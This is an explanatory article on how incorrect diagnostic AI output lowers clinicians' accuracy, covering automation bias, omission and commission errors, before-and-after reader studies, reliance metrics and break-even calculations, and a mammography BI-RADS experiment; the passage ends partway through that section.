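# How Incorrect AI Output Lowers Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy

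## What it means for a diagnostic AI to mislead a clinician

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses a medical image or recording, such as a mammogram, a chest radiograph, a photograph of a skin lesion or an electrocardiogram (ECG), and gives a clinician a result. In most settings the clinician still makes the diagnosis and can disregard the software. When the result is wrong, some clinicians follow it, including some who would have reached the right diagnosis on their own. Researchers usually discuss this loss of accuracy as automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of examining the evidence oneself.

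In an experiment at Seoul National University, a thoracic radiologist with 17 years of experience read a chest radiograph from a 65-year-old man's health checkup. Without AI, the radiologist drew a box around a mass in the upper right lung and called it lung cancer. In a later session, the same radiologist saw the radiograph with an AI model's output of "normal" and changed the answer to normal. The first answer was correct, as a CT scan showed a 3-cm mass in the right upper lobe and pathology identified an invasive adenocarcinoma. *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the case.

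The release also describes the reverse case. A radiologist with 16 years of experience read a 71-year-old man's radiograph as normal, then saw an AI heat map with a score of 89% and correctly marked a cancer, which was a 6.8-cm tumour. Both radiologists gave up their own reading for the software's, so whether the diagnosis improved or worsened depended on whether the software was right.

### What the software shows, and how it can be wrong

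Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious regions of an image. Older CAD systems predate deep learning, the technique behind most current tools. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA's guidance for makers of CAD software, includes examples such as programs that mark masses and clusters of microcalcifications (specks of calcium that can accompany cancer) on mammograms, or polyps on CT scans of the colon. A mark on healthy tissue is a false positive, and disease left unmarked is a false negative. A mark can also land beside the lesion. The guidance lists a mark's distance from the abnormality, its size, its shape and the number of marks as factors that may affect how well the clinician reads the image.

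Other software labels the whole image. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the top right corner of each chest radiograph, and in one session added a box around the suspicious region. A label without a box can be correct by accident. If a radiograph shows a tumour in the left lung, "Abnormal" is correct even if the software reacted to a harmless shadow in the right lung, and a reader looking for the reason for the label may settle on the shadow.

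Scores and probabilities are harder to call wrong than a missing mark. If the software gives a 30% probability of cancer to a patient who has cancer, the number becomes an error once somebody sets a threshold above 30% and treats everyone below it as healthy. A heat map colours the image by how likely each area is to contain disease, so it can also be wrong about location, even when the overall score is sound.

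Some tools go further and propose an assessment. In breast imaging, this is often a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious an image is. The suggested category can be too high or too low by one or more steps. ECG software prints a named diagnosis, and a wrong one names a disease the patient does not have while omitting the one they do have. Language models produce whole paragraphs, which can mix correct findings with invented ones.

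These forms differ in how much work it takes to catch a mistake. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a reader can easily check a flagged region by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis about why AI helps more with some tasks than with others, and no trial in the review tested it. A missing mark, like a wrong conclusion, is hard to check, because the reader has no region to inspect and can only catch the mistake by searching the entire image as if the software were not there.

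### How often the output is wrong

Sensitivity and specificity describe the accuracy of a diagnostic tool or a human reader. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool or reader classifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases classified as healthy. Both depend on a reference standard, the evidence that counts as the true diagnosis, which may be pathology, follow-up or the verdict of an expert panel. When the standard is a panel's verdict, a "wrong" output is strictly one that disagrees with the panel.

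In *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, Aggarwal, Sounderajah and colleagues (2021) pooled the published studies and found that deep learning detected abnormal chest radiographs with a sensitivity of 87.3% and a specificity of 89.4%. Bernstein and colleagues round these to 87% and 89% and calculate that 13 of every 100 people with disease get a false "normal" and 11 of every 100 without it get a false "abnormal".

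If 100 of 1,000 patients (10%) have the disease, the tool would miss 13 of those 100 and raise a false alarm for 99 of the 900 healthy patients. That makes 112 wrong outputs, about one for every nine patients. The table repeats the calculation for a rarer and a more common disease, with figures rounded to whole numbers.

| Patients with disease, per 1,000 | False-negative outputs | False-positive outputs | All wrong outputs | Share of "abnormal" outputs that are wrong |
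|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 1 | 109 | 110 | 93% |
| 100 (10%) | 13 | 99 | 112 | 53% |
| 500 (50%) | 65 | 55 | 120 | 11% |

Prevalence barely affects the total number of errors, because the tool is wrong about 11% of healthy people and 13% of sick ones, but it greatly affects which kind of error is more common. At a prevalence of 1%, nearly all the wrong outputs are false alarms, and a clinician would see around 680 "normal" results for each one that misses disease, which makes the missed case hard to catch. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article on the risks of machine learning in medicine, describes a related problem called automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over.

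The bottom row is closer to many experiments than to clinical practice. Researchers often use enriched test sets, which contain far more disease or far more AI errors than clinicians see in practice. Half of the radiographs showed lung cancer in both the Seoul experiment and the one by Bernstein and colleagues.

The 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity are rough estimates, with 95% confidence intervals of 76.2% to 98.5% and 86.0% to 92.9%. Per 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, the software could miss anywhere from one or two patients with the disease to 24, and raise 64 to 126 false alarms. Aggarwal and colleagues searched the literature only up to January 2020, found large differences between studies, and warn that the variation in methods can make the software look more accurate than it is. Newer tools may well be more accurate, but one that reached 95% on both measures would still give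 50 wrong outputs per 1,000 patients at any prevalence.

### Automation bias, omission and commission

A wrong output harms the diagnosis only if the clinician goes along with it. Psychologists first described that step in aviation. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in glass cockpits, where screens and computers take over much of the monitoring. They use the term automation bias for errors that arise when people treat "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as when a pilot relies on a message on the screen and stops looking at the instruments. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, although those who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared,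 so a person's own account of why they trusted the machine is weak evidence.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. In breast screening, a radiologist who misses a cancer because the software left it unmarked makes an omission error, and one who recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark makes a commission error.

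Skitka tested both on 80 undergraduates in a simple flight simulation. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid gave no message for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six.

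Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although accurate gauges were on the same screen. They made these errors even though they underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Overall, the aided group still did better, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided group. Because these were students doing a low-stakes task, the sizes of these effects do not transfer to a hospital, but the results show that a tool can raise total accuracy and still create new errors.

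Omission and commission are easy to tell apart when the software issues alerts, since an alert either appears or does not. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. Participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they worked without the software, and they also acted on false alerts.

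The distinction between omission and commission errors blurs when the output is a category or a diagnosis. The first Seoul case ended in a missed cancer with no warning on it, which looks like an omission. But the radiologist had already found the cancer and withdrew the finding after seeing an explicit "normal", which is following wrong advice, a commission. Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors, that people do not look for contrary evidence or that they see it and discount it, and the case does not show which happened at the second reading. This ambiguity affects many cases, because *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that automated advice reportedly influences clinicians most when it says a case is normal.

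An AI can also mislead a clinician by naming the wrong diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need. One incorrect diagnosis can lead to both a commission error, such as prescribing those drugs, and an omission error, such as failing to look for the patient's actual rhythm. It is safer to record the error in the output separately from the clinician's response.

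### Errors the AI caused, and errors the clinician would have made anyway

A clinician and an AI can both miss the same cancer without either influencing the other, because some images are hard to read. In the Seoul experiment, the better of two AI models made no mistakes on the easy radiographs but was right on only 39% of the most difficult ones. If AI tends to fail on the same images as clinicians, then attributing every shared error to the AI exaggerates the harm.

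The remedy is to measure how well clinicians diagnose the same cases without AI. Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose true diagnosis is known. The FDA guidance gives one reason for using them, which is that testing under real clinical conditions may require an impractically large number of patients when a disease is very rare. It also says that a laboratory can hardly reproduce clinical conditions.

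Unaided reading, which is interpretation without any AI output, supplies the baseline. Skitka's students without the aid provided a baseline for omissions but not for commissions, since they had no wrong instruction to obey. In diagnosis, unaided reading can provide both, because a radiologist can call a healthy patient sick without AI. Bernstein and colleagues chose eight healthy patients' radiographs to carry a false "Abnormal" label. Their radiologists asked for a follow-up CT scan 51.4% of the time when reading these radiographs unaided, and 86.0% of the time when the false label was shown without a box. Only the difference, about 35 percentage points, can be attributed to the output. For the four cancers chosen to carry a false "Normal" label, the unaided miss rate was 2.7%, so almost any miss in the later sessions was new. The study analysed five radiologists, and the interval around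 the 51.4% runs from 19.4% to 82.3%, so the subtraction illustrates the method but doesn't give a firm estimate.

The order of reading determines what an experimenter can observe. In concurrent reading, the clinician sees the AI output from the start and never commits to an independent answer. The experimenter therefore cannot identify which individual diagnoses the AI made wrong, and can measure the loss only as a gap between aided and unaided results. In human-first reading, the clinician records one answer before seeing the output and another afterward. A change from a correct answer to an incorrect one is a harmful switch. If both answers are wrong, the clinician would have erred anyway, though the incorrect output may have removed a chance to reconsider.

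*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) applies this rule by counting a commission error only where the first answer was correct before a false finding arrived. The study tested AI agents, not clinicians, but the rule works for people too. However, it doesn't account for the fact that someone who looks at the same radiograph twice may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the software. The radiologist in Seoul might have dropped the box at a second reading without AI. A single case cannot exclude that, but a comparison group that reads the images twice without AI would show how often it happens.

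## How the accuracy loss is measured

Average accuracy can rise with AI even while clinicians make dozens of errors they would have avoided without it. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, tested a language model that uses recordings of a patient's voice to suggest one of seven categories, such as a benign growth on the vocal folds, an immobile vocal fold, or a cancerous or precancerous lesion. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat clinicians each categorised 25 patients from the recordings and some clinical information. One to two weeks later, they reviewed the same material with their first answer and a card showing the model's category and reasons, then kept or changed their answer. The reference standard was the specialists' diagnosis after looking at the larynx, with pathology for the cancers.

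Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% over the 800 pairs of answers, a net gain of 56 correct answers. In 99 pairs the answer changed from wrong to right, and in 43 it changed from right to wrong. A tool that corrected 56 answers and changed none from right to wrong would have produced the same two averages.

To measure the loss, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI output was wrong. They use three comparisons, and on the same data the largest result can be more than four times the smallest.

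### Three comparisons

The easiest way to measure the loss is to compare clinicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong with their accuracy when it was right. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a study of clinicians diagnosing autism with software support, reports 62.5% accuracy when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, and treats the gap as characteristic of automation bias.

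But accuracy with correct output and accuracy with wrong output are measured on different cases, and the cases that the software gets wrong may be harder for clinicians too. In the laryngeal study, unaided clinicians were right 55.2% of the time on the cases that the model got right and 38.6% of the time on the cases that it got wrong, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. With the card, they were right 70.0% and 29.9% of the time, a gap of about 40 points. So nearly 17 of the 40 points reflect harder cases, nearly 15 are the benefit of correct output, and only about 9 are the loss from wrong output. Treating the whole gap as automation bias would overstate the loss more than fourfold.

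A better comparison uses clinicians' unaided accuracy on the same cases as its baseline, so that the difficulty of the cases cancels out. In the laryngeal study, accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong fell from 38.6% unaided to 29.9% with AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a similar loss on such cases, from 63% to 53%. These losses are still net figures, which don't show how many answers changed in each direction. The laryngeal loss of 8.7 points consists of 28 answers that went from right to wrong and five that went from wrong to right.

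The remaining comparison is between each clinician's answers before and after seeing the AI output, as in human-first reading. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, used this method and found that accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was incorrect.

Counting only how often clinicians agree with wrong AI output can exaggerate automation bias, because some would have made the same diagnosis without the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. The pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 (78%), but in 81 of those 93 the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong. The other 12 were harmful switches from a correct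 unassisted diagnosis to the AI's wrong one.

Those 12 switches are only 0.2% of all the observations, partly because the tool was very accurate. A harmful switch was possible only where the AI was wrong and the unassisted diagnosis was right. At most 39 observations fit that description: the 12 switches and the 27 cases where the pathologist did not match the wrong prediction. Pathologists therefore made a harmful switch in at least 31% of the cases where one was possible, and this rate is the measure of how well they resisted the AI's errors.

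### Eight patterns of reliance

In *Calibrating Reliance*, a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini apply the before-and-after method by giving each case a three-digit code. The digits show whether the clinician's first answer, the AI's output and the clinician's final answer, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). The last column of the table sorts the 800 laryngeal assessments in the same way.

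| Pattern | What happened | Laryngeal assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Clinician and AI both right, answer kept | 281 |
| 110 | Clinician and AI both right, clinician changed to a wrong answer | 15 |
| 101 | Clinician kept a right answer against wrong output | 74 |
| 100 | Clinician gave up a right answer after wrong output | 28 |
| 011 | Clinician corrected a wrong answer after right output | 94 |
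| 010 | Clinician kept a wrong answer against right output | 146 |
| 001 | Clinician and AI both wrong, clinician found the right answer | 5 |
| 000 | Wrong throughout | 157 |

Cabitza and colleagues define misuse as pattern 100, so the amount of misuse is simply the count $N_{100}$. Disuse is pattern 010, in which the clinician would have done better to follow the AI. They measure automation bias by comparing the odds of losing a right answer to wrong output with the odds of keeping it, where $N$ is the number of all cases:

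$$\text{AB} = \log\left(\frac{N_{100}/(N-N_{100})}{N_{101}/(N-N_{101})}\right)$$

For the laryngeal data, this is the logarithm of (28/772) ÷ (74/726), or −1.03. The value is zero when clinicians give up as many right answers as they keep, and negative when they keep more. A negative value therefore doesn't rule out automation bias. Here, clinicians gave up 28 of 102 right answers. The formula for self-anchoring bias, the tendency to stick to one's own first answer, replaces $N_{100}$ with $N_{010}$ and $N_{101}$ with $N_{011}$. It gives +0.52 for the laryngeal data because clinicians kept more wrong answers than they corrected.

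Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use simpler proportions. Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that people keep when the AI contradicts them with a wrong one:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{N_{101}}{N_{100}+N_{101}}$$

In the laryngeal study, this proportion is 74 out of 102, or 72.5%, and the remaining 27.5% is the rate of harmful switches. The matching measure for correct advice, relative AI reliance, is $N_{011}/(N_{010}+N_{011})$, or 94 out of 240 (39.2%). These proportions are easier to interpret than the logarithm and do not depend directly on the AI's accuracy.

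The patterns lose some information when there are more than two possible answers. In the laryngeal study, clinicians changed 28 answers from right to wrong after seeing wrong output. They switched to the model's category in 24 of these and to another wrong category in four. Hou and colleagues count only the 24, which gives a rate of 23.5%. In another 33 assessments, a clinician switched from one wrong category to the model's different wrong category. Those changes did not affect accuracy, although the model clearly influenced them.

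Researchers also disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of reliance and found three competing views. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, so most of this evidence does not come from clinicians or other experts. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions.

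In Schemmer and colleagues' account, if the AI's errors are random and undetectable, the best policy for a person who is less accurate than the AI is to follow it every time. That person will still make harmful switches, so a harmful switch is evidence that the AI's output changed a right answer, but not that the person was careless.

### Six human-first studies together

Cabitza and colleagues pooled six of their group's studies, in which more than 300 medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's opinion and then gave a final diagnosis. Twelve radiologists read knee MRI scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for fractures on spinal X-rays, 21 professionals read ECGs, and 274 took part in three endoscopy studies. The AI was right 78% or 80% of the time in every study except the ECG one, for which the paper gives no figure.

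When the AI contradicted them, clinicians kept their own answer in a pooled 72% of cases (95% confidence interval 67% to 78%) and deferred in 28% (22% to 33%). Average accuracy rose by 3.5 points according to the results section, but by 2 points according to the abstract. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse is the more common and consequential problem, and that automation bias was negligible.

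The paper's data fit the first conclusion better than the second. The pooled automation bias is −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table. If harmful switches are a small part of all cases, either value means that clinicians gave up roughly one in six of the right answers that the AI contradicted. That is well under half, but it matters for patients who lose a correct diagnosis. The corresponding values for self-anchoring bias, 0.56 and 0.70, mean that clinicians kept about six in ten of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They kept right answers more often than wrong ones, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

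The group that deferred most also gained more accuracy than the group that deferred least. The spinal X-ray readers deferred 44% of the time and gained 9.4 points of accuracy, while the knee MRI readers deferred 13% of the time and gained 1 point.

The paper's overall score of 28% understates appropriate reliance. When the clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rose. A radiologist who was right and stayed at the top of the six-point confidence scale therefore counts against the score. The human-first procedure may also contribute to the low rate of deference, since people who have just recorded an answer may want to defend it. The 72% cannot be used as an estimate for concurrent reading, where clinicians do not record an answer first.

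### The net effect and the break-even point

Whether a tool helps overall depends on the gain when it is right, the loss when it is wrong, and how often it is right. Let $G$ be the gain in accuracy on cases with correct output, $L$ the loss on cases with wrong output, and $p$ the share of cases with correct output. The net change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = pG-(1-p)L$$

In the laryngeal study, $G$ was 14.7 points and $L$ was 8.7 points. The model was right in 536 of the 800 assessments, so $p$ was 0.67. The gain adds 0.67 × 14.7 = 9.9 points and the loss subtracts 0.33 × 8.7 = 2.9 points, which leaves the 7 points seen in the averages.

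Gain and loss cancel when $pG=(1-p)L$, which gives the break-even accuracy:

$$p^{*}=\frac{L}{G+L}$$

For the laryngeal data, $p^{*}$ is 8.7 ÷ 23.4, or 37%. A model would lower these clinicians' average accuracy only if it were wrong in more than 63% of cases. The radiography study allows the same calculation for all its participants and for its students separately.

| Readers | Gain when the AI was right | Loss when the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
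|---|---|---|---|
| Laryngeal study, all clinicians | 14.7 points | 8.7 points | 37% |
| Radiography study, all participants | 13.4 points | 4.8 points | 26% |
| Radiography study, students | 13.0 points | 9.6 points | 42% |

Because these thresholds are low, a tool can regularly mislead clinicians and still improve their accuracy in a trial. Such an improvement does not show that clinicians were good at spotting errors. When the laryngeal clinicians disagreed with the model, they adopted its category 39% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, a difference too small for Hou and colleagues to count as firm evidence that they were selective. Accuracy rose mainly because the model was right more often than it was wrong. The same willingness to switch would lower accuracy with a bad model, which is the sort of reason Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues warn against conflating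 reliance with decision quality.

The 37% break-even figure is uncertain. The 95% interval for the laryngeal gain runs from 6.8 to 23.6 points, and the interval for the loss runs from 1.2 to 18.6. Combining the smallest gain with the largest loss would put the threshold at 73%, and the reverse would put it at 5%. These extremes exaggerate the doubt about this particular model, because the interval for the net change, 1.7 to 13.5 points, is entirely above zero. But they leave little reason to treat 37% as a constant. The formula also assumes that $G$ and $L$ stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes, and clinicians who noticed a tool failing in more than half of cases would probably stop relying on it.

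The formula also counts every error equally, whether it is a missed cancer or a benign growth put in the wrong category. In the laryngeal study, 99 answers improved and 43 got worse, so the benefit would disappear if the average new error did 2.3 times as much harm as the average corrected error. For cancerous and precancerous lesions, the card raised sensitivity from 53.9% to 75.0% and lowered specificity from 90.6% to 88.1%, so on the most serious diagnosis the changes mostly favoured patients.

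### When the reference standard changes

All of these calculations depend on knowing when the AI was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored one set of decisions against two reference standards and got different results. Their participants were 51 Hungarian secondary-school students, not clinicians, who looked for osteoarthritis on 50 knee radiographs with and without AI. The AI was wrong on 15 of the 50 according to the labels in the public collection that supplied the images.

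Baltay and colleagues count a decision as over-reliance when the student's final answer agrees with a wrong AI output. Judged by the public labels, this happened in 15.6% of the decisions made with AI. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then reviewed the images independently and graded 23 as doubtful, between healthy and diseased. Dropping those 23 images and keeping the public labels for the other 27 lowered the rate to 11.4%. Replacing the public labels with the panel's lowered it to 7.8%, half the original rate, even though the students' answers were the same.

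Part of the fall occurred because the share of wrong outputs dropped from 15 of 50 images to seven of 27 and then six of 27. But students also accepted a smaller share of the wrong outputs, down from 52% to 44% and then 35%.

The type of error also depended on how the doubtful images were handled. On the 27 clear images, students over-relied on the AI only by accepting false negatives, because it made no false-positive errors there. If the doubtful images are added back and counted as healthy, over-reliance rises to 13.9% of decisions, mostly from accepting false positives. If they are counted as diseased, it rises to 20.9%, all from accepting false negatives. A researcher could therefore report either that AI mostly causes false alarms or that it only causes missed disease.

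The AI's apparent benefit also depended on which labels were used to score the students. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% by the public labels. It rose from 78.4% to 80.8% by the panel's labels on the clear images, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The gain by the public labels was concentrated on the 23 doubtful images. The developers had trained the AI on labels from the same collection, so its output steered students towards that collection's way of labelling doubtful knees.

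Baltay and colleagues do not claim that their panel was right. Its members agreed only slightly on the five-grade scale, with a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pathology is a more reliable reference for a suspected cancer than a grading scale is for early arthritis, so uncertainty about the correct answer should be smaller in studies with biopsy-proven disease than in those where experts grade severity.

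Over-reliance in this sense is also much broader than harmful switching. By the public labels, about 400 decisions counted as over-reliance, but only 59 answers changed from right to wrong after students saw the AI's output. In most of the 400, the student had already made the same mistake before seeing it.

### Few errors, enriched test sets and reading order

An accurate AI makes few errors, so researchers have few chances to observe the harm. In the lung pathology trial, only 120 of more than 5,000 assisted observations involved wrong output. The laryngeal model was much less accurate, but each clinician still saw only about eight wrong outputs and had about three chances to make a harmful switch, which is too few to tell a cautious clinician from a credulous one.

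Several clinicians also assess the same cases. The 264 laryngeal assessments with wrong output came from only 55 patients, so one misleading voice could account for several clinicians' errors. Hou and colleagues allowed for this by resampling both clinicians and patients, which is why the interval around their 8.7-point loss is so wide. Some of Cabitza and colleagues' intervals look too narrow. Seven specialists each read 12 spinal X-rays, for a total of 84 readings. Even if all 84 were independent and the AI had contradicted the specialist every time, a 44% rate of deference would have an interval of about 33% to 55%, but the reported interval is 39% to 50%.

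Enriched test sets contain more AI errors. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes an experiment in which the AI output was wrong for 47% of 60 mammograms (14 false negatives and 14 false positives). Enrichment gives a steadier estimate of the loss on wrong outputs but distorts the average over the whole set. With the laryngeal values of $G$ and $L$, the net gain would be 3 points if half the outputs were wrong and about 12 points if a tenth were wrong. An average from an enriched set therefore needs reweighting before anyone applies it to practice.

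A test set full of errors may prevent automation complacency, and reweighting can't correct for that. The order of the errors may matter too. Sánchez points out that in their mammography experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility before introducing wrong ones.

Hou and colleagues always put the unaided round first and had no group that reviewed its answers without the card, so some of the 28 lost answers may have been second thoughts. As a rough check, they looked at cases where the model agreed with a clinician's correct answer, and 5.1% of those answers were still changed. At that rate, clinicians would have changed about five of 102 answers, far fewer than 28. The true background rate could be higher, though, because clinicians are less likely to reconsider an answer that the card confirms, and the cases the model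 got wrong were harder. Showing clinicians their first answer probably reduced the number of changes by encouraging them to keep it.

Randomising the order of the sessions partly solves this problem. Baltay and colleagues had about half their students use the AI in the first session and the rest in the second, 28 days later. Judged by the panel's standard, students did worse in the second session (odds ratio 0.76). If every student had used the AI second, that decline would have looked like harm caused by the AI.

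### A pooled odds ratio of 4.89

The choice of comparison matters most when a review combines studies into one estimate. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a student poster, pools five studies of mammography, chest radiography and MRI and reports an odds ratio of 4.89 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18). It concludes that radiologists followed incorrect AI recommendations at high rates.

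The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers divided by the number of incorrect ones, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. The poster's most striking example is an odds ratio of 15.57 for the Dratsch experiment, in which inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% on mammograms with correct suggestions and 19.8% on mammograms with wrong ones. The ratio therefore combines the harm from wrong output with the benefit of correct output and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. The poster's abstract does not specify which conditions it compares for the other four studies.

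In the laryngeal data, the odds ratio is about 5.5 when right-output cases are compared with wrong-output cases, but about 1.5 when unaided answers are compared with aided answers on the wrong-output cases. A pooled value near 5 could therefore reflect a loss of 9 percentage points, and it does not show that AI caused a fivefold increase in errors. Odds ratios also look larger than the percentages behind them, since 79.7% is only four times 19.8%. The poster's conclusion is about how often radiologists followed wrong advice, which this kind of odds ratio does not measure.

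The AAAI analysis is a stronger synthesis because it was peer-reviewed and uses answers recorded before and after clinicians saw the AI's opinion, which makes it possible to separate harmful switches from errors they had already made. However, all six studies were simulations from one research group, and the estimate of about one harmful switch in six chances averages over tasks as different as reading ECGs and endoscopy videos. A single study that also measures unaided accuracy on the same cases is a better guide to the size of the loss in a particular kind of reading than either pooled figure.

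## Wrong assessment categories in mammography

After reading a mammogram, a radiologist assigns a BI-RADS category. Categories 1 and 2 mean normal or benign findings and usually lead back to routine screening. Category 3 is intermediate and usually leads to another scan after a short interval, while categories 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. The category is not a diagnosis, but RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) calls it crucial in determining the next steps in care.

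The harm from a wrong category depends on where the error falls on the scale. Grading a category 2 mammogram as category 1 changes nothing for the patient. Raising a 3 to a 4 can send a healthy woman for a biopsy, and lowering a 4 to a 3 can leave a cancer untreated until the follow-up scan.

A category suggested by software can pull the radiologist's own assessment towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the suggestion appears before the radiologist looks at the image, it can create an expectation, and a radiologist who expects a benign result may search less thoroughly. If it appears while the radiologist is examining the image, it can sway a choice between two neighbouring categories when the radiologist is unsure.

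In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents graded 223 breasts without AI. They chose the same category as a panel of two experts in only 46.6% of readings, but came within one category in 88.6%. An AI suggestion that is wrong by one category will often look reasonable to readers who are frequently off by one themselves.

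### Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms

The best-known test of wrong categories is the experiment behind the odds ratio of 15.57 in the student poster. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms using a simulated AI that the radiologists believed was a newly developed product. It suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram and displayed a heat map that could be turned off. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

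| Readers | Average time reading mammograms | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

On average, an inexperienced reader correctly graded two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and a very experienced reader correctly graded five or six. "Inexperienced" here means new to mammography. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives that group's average experience as 2.8 years, which presumably includes all radiology experience.

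The very experienced group had only five members. Based on the spread of their scores, the 95% confidence interval around their 45.5% is about 34% to 57%, compared with about 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Dratsch and colleagues also measured the degree of bias, meaning how far wrong suggestions shifted readers' grades. When the suggested category was too high, the average was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. The inexperienced group differed significantly from each of the others. The 4.0 is unlikely to be an average shift per mammogram, since the scale from 1 to 5 spans only four steps. The score probably adds up the shifts over several mammograms, so it is better for comparing groups than for predicting how far one grade will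 move.

The accuracy figures combine upward and downward shifts and count every wrong grade equally, whether or not it would have changed the patient's care. They can't be converted into a number of missed cancers or unnecessary biopsies.

### How much of the gap is harm

The accuracy figures of 82% and 45.5% for experienced radiologists both come from readings with AI, on different mammograms, although RSNA's phrase "saw their accuracy fall" sounds like a before-and-after comparison. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with unaided reading. Like the poster's odds ratio, the gap of 37 to 60 points therefore includes both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

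Correct suggestions probably helped the less experienced readers substantially. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists who had read mammograms for five months did about as well as those who had read them for nearly 11 years. The two groups are unlikely to have been equally accurate without help.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how the gap divides. Suppose that a reader adopts a share $f$ of the suggestions without question, whether they are right or wrong, and grades the remaining mammograms with the reader's usual unaided accuracy $a$. If the two sets of mammograms are equally difficult, then

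$$\text{accuracy with right suggestions}=f+(1-f)a$$

$$\text{accuracy with wrong suggestions}=(1-f)a$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $f$, so the gap equals the share of suggestions adopted. Dividing the accuracy with wrong suggestions by $1-f$ then gives $a$.

| Readers | Suggestions adopted | Implied unaided accuracy | Implied gain from right suggestions | Implied loss from wrong suggestions |
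|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 49% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 57% | 24 points | 32 points |
| Very experienced | 37% | 72% | 10 points | 27 points |

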